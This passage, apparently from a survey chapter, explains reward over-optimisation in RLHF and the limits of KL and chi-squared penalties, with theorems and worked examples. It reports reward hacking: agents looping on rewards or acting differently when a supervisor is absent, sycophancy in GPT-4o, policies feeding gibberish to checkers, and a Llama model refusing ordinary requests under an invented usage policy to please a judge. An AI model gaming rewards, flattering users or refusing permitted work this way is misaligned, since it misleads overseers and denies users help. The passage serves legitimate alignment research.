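More recent experiments have found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), models train on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. On a medical task, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell by only a few points, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

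True reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery among the other possibilities. A legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO in *Better Call Reward* (2026) came close to immediate decline. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. By the end of training, its accuracy on a set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

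The recorded KL values are probably averages per token, so the policy probably changed more than the value of only 0.007 at step 45 suggests. If that value covered whole answers, a standard bound (Pinsker's inequality) would allow accuracy to change by at most about 8 points between steps 15 and 45, but it fell by 17. Chance may explain part of the difference in so small a test. KL figures from different experiments are hard to compare if some are averages per token and others cover whole answers.

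KL is a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure across methods or models, even when it is defined the same way. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved much further in KL than best-of-N, yet peaked at a higher gold reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares Pythia models trained with a bonus for varied output and no reference to the base policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at KL values that the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be too loose for another.

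### More capable agents and sudden changes

Optimisation also becomes stronger as the system doing it becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related measure, and one monitored only part of the road. For each proxy, they trained agents whose neural networks ranged in size by a factor of a hundred or more.

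With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to lower true reward. In four of these cases the decline was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. For example, in one traffic task the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Small networks learn to merge a car smoothly onto a motorway. Networks above a certain size learn to stop the car on the slip road, because the many cars already on the motorway then never have to brake. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never arrives. Nothing in the smaller networks' behaviour indicates that this will happen, so a developer who extrapolated from their results would have expected further improvement.

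The other four proxies did not cause this harm as networks grew, though one of them, in Riverraid, produced the usual rise and fall when training continued longer. In most tasks, proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation, even under the trained policies.

These agents started from scratch, without a competent base policy or a KL penalty. But Pan and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on methods that penalise distance. They measured how far other policies' actions differed from those of a policy they had checked and found acceptable, to see whether a large distance could identify the harmful ones. In one traffic task, a harmful policy was further away than an acceptable one in 89% of pairs. In the COVID-19 task the figure was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. These percentages are rough, since each task had only about a dozen policies, but no distance measure they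 tried worked well on every task.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) extended such tests to language models by turning the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017, into text. Some of the games have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, using GRPO with a small KL penalty.

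In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps but earns reward for each arrow tile it crosses in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. In Absent Supervisor, a short cut incurs a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The experimenters had to stop this model's runs in both games before they converged. Before training, all these models had scored poorly on both rewards, with no comparable gap between the two rewards.

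This reward hacking does not follow the rise and fall of the earlier curves. In Absent Supervisor, the larger models' hidden reward rose, but less than their observed reward. In Boat Race, the exploit scored no better than the intended behaviour. A much larger Qwen model, tested without training on the game, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The trained models settled on the loop because they found it immediately and never sampled a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao tried prompting the models to explore, crediting individual steps and adding a bonus for random variation, but none of these helped. Less optimisation pressure would not have led the models to complete laps either, because they never produced the behaviour that training should have reinforced.

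### Goblins in ChatGPT

Companies seldom publish training curves for their products, so most evidence from released models comes from accounts written after something went wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless but persistent habit. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models also put gremlins, trolls and raccoons into their metaphors.

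An optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the model was told to be playful, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. OpenAI had trained the personality with a separate reward. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same task without either word.

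The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instruction, where it grew during training by nearly the same proportion. Reinforcement learning changes parameters used for all prompts, so a reward that applies to one kind of prompt can alter behaviour on others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model produces more of them. Some of its outputs are then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mention goblins.

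This loop can defeat a KL penalty because it moves the point from which the penalty measures distance. Suppose developers train to the optimum π\* at β = 1, use that policy's outputs to build the next base policy, and train again with the same reward and β. The second round multiplies each probability by exp(U) again, so the result equals a single round at β = 0.5. In the three-answer example, the first round raises the exploit from 1% to 12% and true reward from 0.28 to 0.35. The second raises the exploit to 59% and lowers true reward to −0.28. If developers measure each round's distance only from its own starting point, neither round looks more aggressive.

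As a lasting fix, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered such words out of its training data. It did not change the training objective. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

The case is good evidence that a small preference in one reward can become a visible habit across a product. It does not show how much optimisation pressure that took, because OpenAI published no KL values or penalty weight and did not compare runs of different strength. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, and does not measure how strongly it favoured them. The account also does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused data. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4,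 although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This is consistent with a habit inherited through data, but the faulty reward may also have affected its training.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

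OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of the changes.

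On this account, the proxy reward had changed. Such a change can make a policy more sycophantic without extra optimisation pressure, as an invented example shows. Suppose the base policy agrees with a mistaken user half the time, the primary signal scores agreement one point below correction, and user ratings score it one point above. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, agreement scores 0.6 points below correction overall, and at β = 0.5 the optimal policy agrees 23% of the time. If the weights are 40% and 60%, agreement scores 0.2 points above correction, and the optimal policy agrees 60% of the time at the same β. A smaller β would make the first policy less sycophantic and the second more so.

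OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used, so it was likely to share their bias. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

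Again, most of the remedies did not involve the training objective. OpenAI restored the old model and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also promised to refine its "core training techniques" but did not say which ones. Because the rollback reversed the whole update at once, it does not show whether a stronger penalty or a shorter training run would have made the new reward acceptable. If users do rate agreement higher on average, either change would have reduced both the sycophancy and the update's intended improvements.

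## The KL penalty and the errors it does not stop

A reward model is most reliable on outputs that resemble its training data. In RLHF, that data comes mostly from the base policy or similar models, so a policy that stays close to the base policy should mostly produce outputs that the reward model scores accurately enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe keeping the policy within this reliable range as the main purpose of the KL penalty. They find that whether the penalty works depends on how large the rarest errors are and whether errors are related to quality.

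### What a limit on KL guarantees

If the base policy produces some kind of output with probability q and the new policy produces it with probability p, the KL divergence between the two policies is at least

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the base policy gives an output probability q = 0 and the trained policy gives it any positive probability p, the KL divergence is infinite, so a policy with finite KL can't do anything that the base policy never does. If q is small but positive, a limit on KL restricts p. A policy within one nat of the base policy (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) can produce an output with q of one in a million at most 9.5% of the time, and one with q of one in a trillion at most 4.3%.

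So a millionfold drop in base probability only about halves the ceiling, which is why some researchers prefer penalties based on squared probability ratios. The ceiling also does little to limit errors the base policy already makes often. In the earlier sycophancy example, agreement with a mistaken user rose from 50% to 88% with a KL divergence of only 0.33 nats.

But other distances can do worse than KL. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compare KL with total variation, which is based on absolute differences in probability. They prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the proxy reward gain probability, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. In the three-answer example, a policy under this limit moves probability straight from the ordinary answer to the exploit. When the exploit reaches 12%, true reward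 has fallen to 0.17. With the same share of exploits, the KL-regularised policy gets 0.35 because it also makes the good answer more common.

### When the rarest errors are very large

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily small.

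The proof constructs such a distribution by raising the total probability of all values above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and scaling down the other probabilities to compensate. Suppose the reward error X exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Then X has mean 1.5, and its values above t have mean 1.5t. If c is 10, these values contribute (10/t)·1.5t = 15 to the new mean, whatever the threshold. The table compares this with an error that exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

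| P(X > t) under the base policy | Threshold t | New P(X > t) | Rise in mean error | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 10.0 |

Raising a rare event's probability from q to p adds about p·log(p/q) nats of KL divergence and raises the mean by p times the event's size. In the first two rows, the size grows with t but log(p/q) grows only with log t, so the same gain in the mean requires less KL divergence at higher thresholds. In the last two, log(p/q) grows as fast as the size, so the required KL divergence stays near 10 nats.

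The second theorem says that under a light-tailed distribution, a limit on KL also limits the mean, which returns to its base value as KL goes to zero. The formula for the penalised objective shows why there is a limit. The objective never exceeds β·log Z, where Z is the base-policy average of exp(U/β), so every policy satisfies

E[U] ≤ β·KL + β·log Z.

If U is light-tailed, Z is finite for a large enough β, and the right-hand side is a finite upper bound. If U has a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the right-hand side gives no bound and the formula for π\* fails. No policy is then optimal, however heavy the penalty, because a larger c always gives a higher penalised reward at a high enough threshold.

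The third theorem extends the construction to language models. Generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore multiply the probability of each complete output by a factor that depends only on its reward, and some rule for choosing the next token produces exactly the resulting distribution. If rewards are heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy.

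If true reward is light-tailed, the second theorem applies to it, so true reward returns to its base level as KL vanishes. Nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is then error. For example, if V always lies between −1 and 1, the changes in the table's first two rows can alter average true reward by at most 0.02 and 0.00002, respectively. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the new policy fails to improve on the base policy but doesn't fall far below it.

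### Light tails are not enough

The fourth theorem covers the favourable case. If true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, expected true reward under π\* grows without limit as β falls. This generalises the earlier example with normal distributions of variance 1, in which expected true reward rose by 1/β.

The theorem assumes that an optimal policy exists at every β, but light tails alone do not guarantee this. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), Z is infinite when β ≤ 1, so no optimal policy exists. The argument requires errors whose tails shrink faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do.

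Independence is the more doubtful assumption. The exploit in the three-answer example has an error of only 4, so the error has a very light tail. Strong optimisation still brings true reward down to −1, because the error falls on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate independence too, and suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though public reward models appear to be light-tailed.

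It would be convenient if errors only had to average zero at every level of quality, but they give a counterexample. V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other outputs have no error. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre output than from exceptional quality, so selecting for high scores cannot raise true reward indefinitely. (They give the limit of true reward as 0. It is actually 1, because the better outputs within the band need a smaller error to reach a given score.)

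The example gets worse if the errors instead affect outputs with V between −3 and −1. The average of exp(X/β) is then exp(2/β²) for these outputs and 1 for the rest. As β decreases, true reward under π\* rises from 0 to 0.70 at β = 1, falls to −0.63 at β = 0.5 and then approaches −1. The reward model's errors are normal and average zero for every kind of output, but they do harm because they vary more among bad outputs than among good ones.

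### What tests of reward models show

Strictly speaking, a language model's rewards cannot be heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context has only finitely many possible inputs. But a heavy-tailed distribution could still describe them well up to very large values. To test this, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

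Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text were approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because they had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The test on Llama's text is more relevant, because no developer would use a base policy that generates random tokens.

Samples of this size provide little information about outputs rarer than one in tens of thousands, so the experimenters also searched directly for high-scoring texts, using a method that other researchers had developed for attacking chatbots. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and had a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of average reward and add 13 nats of KL divergence. A text this improbable would need a score of about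 13,000 to raise the average reward by a full point while adding 0.1 nats.

These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models tested. They are weaker evidence about reward models in general, because both models are small and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The tests also measured U, not the error X. A light-tailed U suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't show whether the errors are independent of quality.

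Even with heavy tails, the theorems prove only that bad policies with low KL exist, not that training finds them. Training learns from sampled outputs, and it would probably never sample one with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ unless reinforcing more common outputs first made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together, which could allow true reward to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL near a fixed target. True reward then has an upper limit, and they argue informally that a policy would eventually gain more from increasing the reward error than from improving its answers.

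They also ran an experiment in which training did find the errors. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, treating an ordinary reward model as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed error based on how many times "the" appeared in the output. They adjusted the penalty weight during training to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" somewhat too often. Later the word filled its outputs, and the proxy reward passed one billion. This error was artificial and presumably easy to find, since the model could add one "the" at a time. Clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

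### A base policy that leaves room for unwanted behaviour

The penalty measures distance from the base policy, so it protects against unwanted behaviour only as far as the base policy avoids it. A pretrained language model imitates the people who wrote its training data. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the imitation takes it 1% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitation is only 0.01 nats, but a policy identical to the imitation has infinite KL divergence from the person.

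In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has little evidence about what the person it imitates would do, so it should give some probability to many actions that the person would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions common.

The paper's main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method averages the predictions of all computer programs, giving more weight to short programs and to those that have predicted well so far. For any program that imitates the trusted person, a longer program can make identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predict whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one. Data from before the event cannot change this ratio, because their predictions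 have been identical until then.

Once the event occurs, a policy can therefore pursue reward for any length of time while adding a total of about Δ bits of KL. That total depends on how complicated the event and the reward are to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it helps extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

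Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and it earned more reward when a sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base policy. With a fixed KL penalty per token, the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. The researchers therefore set a hard limit on the agent's KL divergence from the base policy, of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

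With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, silence was the pattern of the conversation, so the base model gave it a high probability and continuing it added very little to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent partly succeeded in doing the same. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

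A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a policy always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably differs more from human writers than its measured KL suggests. They also found that, with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, although KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore look at total KL rather than KL per token.

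The experiment had only seven runs, and the experimenters discarded one because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that reinforcement learning can turn a base model towards a simple pattern with little KL divergence from that model. It doesn't test the theorem's other premise, that behaviour that gets nearly the highest reward is simple because it is nearly optimal.

"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes keeping the penalty but measuring distance from a more cautious imitation of the person. This imitation takes its most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the correct hypothesis is among those considered, the imitation never makes an action more likely than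 the person would. A policy within a given KL of the imitation is then at least as close to the person, and it can't do anything the person would never do. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitation efficiently, so the proposal hasn't been tested experimentally.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

Several recent recipes for training reasoning models set β to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty is useful for keeping the policy close to outputs that a learned reward model can score accurately, but that a rule that checks the final answer stays accurate as the policy changes. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far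 from its starting point.

*DAPO*'s model reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The paper's breakdown of this gain covers other changes but not the removal of the KL penalty, so the result is not evidence that removing it helped. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as further examples of models trained without the penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They accept that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, but warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge.

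The argument for omitting the KL penalty is sound if the check is correct, because lowering β never reduces expected true reward when U equals V for every output. Omitting the penalty is risky when the reward contains errors, and a reward for mathematics may contain them too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares ways of checking mathematical answers during training, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. One checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task, did well on a fixed test set. After about 450 iterations of policy training, its rewards rose far above GPT-4o's because the policy had learned to answer with single symbols or gibberish that the checker accepted. A rule-based checker showed no such gap, and neither did the small model before it was trained for the task.

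Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* how far this can go with general instructions, where no rule can check the answer. They trained smaller judges on the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against these judges, by default without a KL penalty. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them and adding a note that praised the refusal. In one case it refused to write 350 words about habits for success. The same strategy worked on a public benchmark's judge, and the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

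These refusals are probably very rare under the original Llama model, so a penalty ought to discourage them. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested penalties only with a judge that scores without reasoning. In that setting, the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b fell as training continued, and weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a penalty brought no higher gold reward at a given KL. But even the largest weight was a weak penalty. GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations, and under the formula for π\* with β = 0.1, each additional standard deviation multiplies an output's odds by about 22,000. A much heavier penalty might have prevented the hacking, though it would also have left less room for improvement.

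### Reasons to keep it

Much of the recent evidence for the penalty has little to do with reward errors. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that weight, one point of reward multiplies an output's odds under π\* by e^10,000, so the penalty hardly restricts which policy training could reach. It must have helped by stabilizing the updates during training. The models still learned to exploit their reward. They left out the reasoning they were supposed to write, and when the developers added a reward for length, some padded their answers with empty tags.

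The penalty can also protect abilities that the reward does not measure. *APO* (2025) trained models on images and text, with and without the penalty. The model without it learned a visual mathematics task faster, but later began to get worse while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks. The paper attributes the difference to forgetting, as the unpenalised model drifted from what it had learned earlier.

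In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse a third benefit of the penalty, diversity, in a setting where the reward is always correct. A small model must find a path between two points in a network and receives a reward of 1 for any valid path. Without a penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its paths became less varied until it produced only one for each pair. As diversity disappeared, further training lowered its accuracy on new pairs. With a penalty, the model kept its variety but made more mistakes on the training pairs. The theory predicts this trade-off, because the penalty preserves the base model's preferences whether they are good or bad, which helps a capable base model but can hold back a weak one.

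*Scaling Up RL* (2025) does make the original argument about reward, that staying near a reference model reduces overfitting to spurious reward signals. It also finds that the penalty stabilises long training runs and keeps outputs varied. Over time, however, the penalty comes to dominate the training objective and progress slows. The paper's solution is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. This keeps each stage of training stable but removes any fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original base policy. Reward errors can then build up from one stage to the next, as in the feedback loop behind ChatGPT's goblins.

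## Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

A policy within one nat of the base policy can still turn a one-in-a-million output into almost one in ten. KL allows this because it measures the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, and a logarithm grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the ratio itself. With w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) for that ratio,

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(y)·(w(y) − 1)² = Σ π(y)·w(y) − 1.

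If the base policy produces some output with probability q and the new policy produces it with probability p, χ² is at least (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). A policy with a χ² of 1 can produce a one-in-a-million output at most about 0.1% of the time, and a one-in-a-trillion output at most about 0.0001% of the time. Making an output a million times rarer under the base policy thus lowers its maximum probability by a factor of a thousand, while under a KL limit the maximum only falls by about half. KL never exceeds χ², so a limit on χ² also limits KL, but a policy with a small KL can have a very large χ².

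### Probabilities that grow in a straight line

Suppose training maximises E[U] − λχ² for one prompt. Moving a little probability from one output to another changes the expected proxy reward by the difference in their scores, and it changes the penalty by 2λ times the difference in their ratios. At the optimum no such move helps, so U(y) − 2λ·w(y) is the same for every output that keeps some probability. If all of them do, averaging over the base policy (under which w averages 1) fixes the constant and gives

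w(y) = 1 + (U(y) − E0[U])/(2λ),

where E0 is the average under the base policy. Each extra point of reward adds 1/(2λ) to an output's ratio, while under a KL penalty it multiplies the ratio by exp(1/β). The formula holds until the lowest-scoring output reaches probability zero, at λ = (E0[U] − min U)/2. Below that value, outputs drop out in order of score, and the ratios of the remaining ones still grow linearly in U.

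Multiplying w(y) − 1 by π0(y)·V(y) and summing gives the effect on true reward:

E[V] − E0[V] = Cov0(U, V)/(2λ).

With a KL penalty, the slope of true reward is the covariance between proxy and true reward under the current policy, which can turn negative while samples from the base policy still look fine. With the penalty in this section, the covariance under the base policy determines the whole gain until the first output's probability reaches zero. Over that range, any proxy that correlates positively with true reward on the base policy's outputs improves the policy. If the proxy's errors are uncorrelated with true reward, even if they are not independent of it, the covariance equals the variance of V.

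The table applies this to the three-answer example. Its last column gives the true reward of the KL-penalised policy at the same KL divergence.

| λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | E[U] | E[V] | KL in nats | E[V] with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 0.06 |
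| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 1.47 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2.03 | −0.03 | 2.29 | −0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 4.61 | −1.00 |

At λ = 0.16, the good answer is 3.1 times as common as under the base policy, and the exploit is 9.4 times as common. Under the KL-penalised policy with the same divergence, the good answer is only 1.5 times as common as under the base policy, and the exploit is 37 times as common. Comparing the two at equal KL doesn't bias the result, because the KL-penalised policy never gets above 0.37 at any β.

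The policy stops producing the ordinary answer at exactly λ = 0.16. As λ decreases further, the exploit can gain probability only from the good answer, so true reward falls, dropping below zero at about λ = 0.021. In this example, the χ² penalty delays over-optimisation and raises the maximum true reward, but the policy still produces only the exploit when λ is small enough.

A language model can write a few texts with very low scores, and their probability reaches zero while λ is still large. This matters little if the base policy rarely produces them. If scores are normally distributed and λ equals their standard deviation, the outputs with zero probability make up about 2.3% of the base policy's samples.

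### Why most heavy tails do no harm

Heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL limit, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that they cannot defeat a χ² limit if their variance is finite. For any quantity Y, the change in its average is

E[Y] − E0[Y] = Σ π0(y)·(w(y) − 1)·(Y(y) − E0[Y]),

and the inequality says that this sum is at most the product of two square roots, one of Σ π0·(w − 1)² and the other of Σ π0·(Y − E0[Y])². So

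E[Y] − E0[Y] ≤ √χ² · (standard deviation of Y under the base policy).

The earlier construction raised the average error by 15 points with almost no KL divergence, by increasing the probability of an error above t from 1/t³ to 10/t. Its χ² is about (10/t)²·t³ = 100t, which is 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000. Because this error has a variance of 0.75, any policy that raises its average by 15 must have a χ² of at least 15²/0.75 = 300.

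A χ² penalty stops protecting against errors whose variance is infinite. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5, the same construction adds 30 points of error at a χ² of only about 100/√t, which shrinks toward zero as t grows. Reward models that produce such errors seem unlikely, given that Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal scores on ordinary text. The bound on average error is useful mainly because it requires only the variance of the errors on the base policy's outputs, which can be estimated from samples, whereas the corresponding bound for KL depends on the whole tail.

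### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this inequality into a guarantee about true reward. Designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. For example, someone who wants shorter commutes might reward average speed because the two go together in ordinary traffic. They therefore call U an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with V over the base policy's behaviour. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

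This condition is much easier to meet than Skalse and co-authors' definition of unhackable rewards, which almost no imperfect proxy meets. It allows U and V to differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy never shows. Learned rewards can meet it. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs is at most a fraction ε of the variance of V, then r is at least 1 − ε.

The guarantee follows in three steps. Standardise both rewards by subtracting their base-policy averages and dividing by their base-policy standard deviations. The standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward then has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By Cauchy-Schwarz, its average under any new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Writing G_U and G_V for the new policy's gains in proxy and true reward, measured in those standard deviations, and rearranging:

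G_V ≥ (1/r)·[G_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

The left side is unobservable during training, but training can maximise the right side, which is equivalent to maximising E[U] − λ√χ² with λ = σ_U·√(1 − r²), where σ_U is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Taking the square root changes the meaning of the weight but not the set of policies available, because penalising either χ² or √χ² selects the highest proxy reward for some level of χ².

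In the three-answer example, r is 0.69, so λ is 0.38. The resulting policy gives the exploit 12% of the time. Its true reward is 0.75 and the theorem guarantees at least 0.60, both well above the base policy's 0.28.

But this calculation used the true rewards to find r. A developer who believed that r was 0.90 would choose a smaller λ and get a true reward of 0.43, and one who believed it was 0.95 would get the exploit every time. Even if someone carefully labels 100 outputs from the base policy, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the exploit. U and V then agree on the whole sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also object to relying on one fixed proxy, and optimise against the worst reward that has a given correlation with it.

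The bound doesn't guarantee an improvement either. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would improve both rewards, yet the right side of the inequality is never positive. In their construction, part of the variation in reward comes from starting situations that the policy can't choose. The counterpart in RLHF would be a reward model that scores well overall because it identifies which prompts are easy, which doesn't help a policy learn how to answer them. The bound is still useful as a test, because a positive right side means that the policy is better than the base policy, provided that r is correct.

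### States as well as actions

A chatbot that answers one prompt chooses its whole output at once, but an agent that acts over many steps also influences which situations it faces next. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a penalty should account for those situations. Their bound uses each policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits over time, with later steps discounted. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions two policies would take in the same state.

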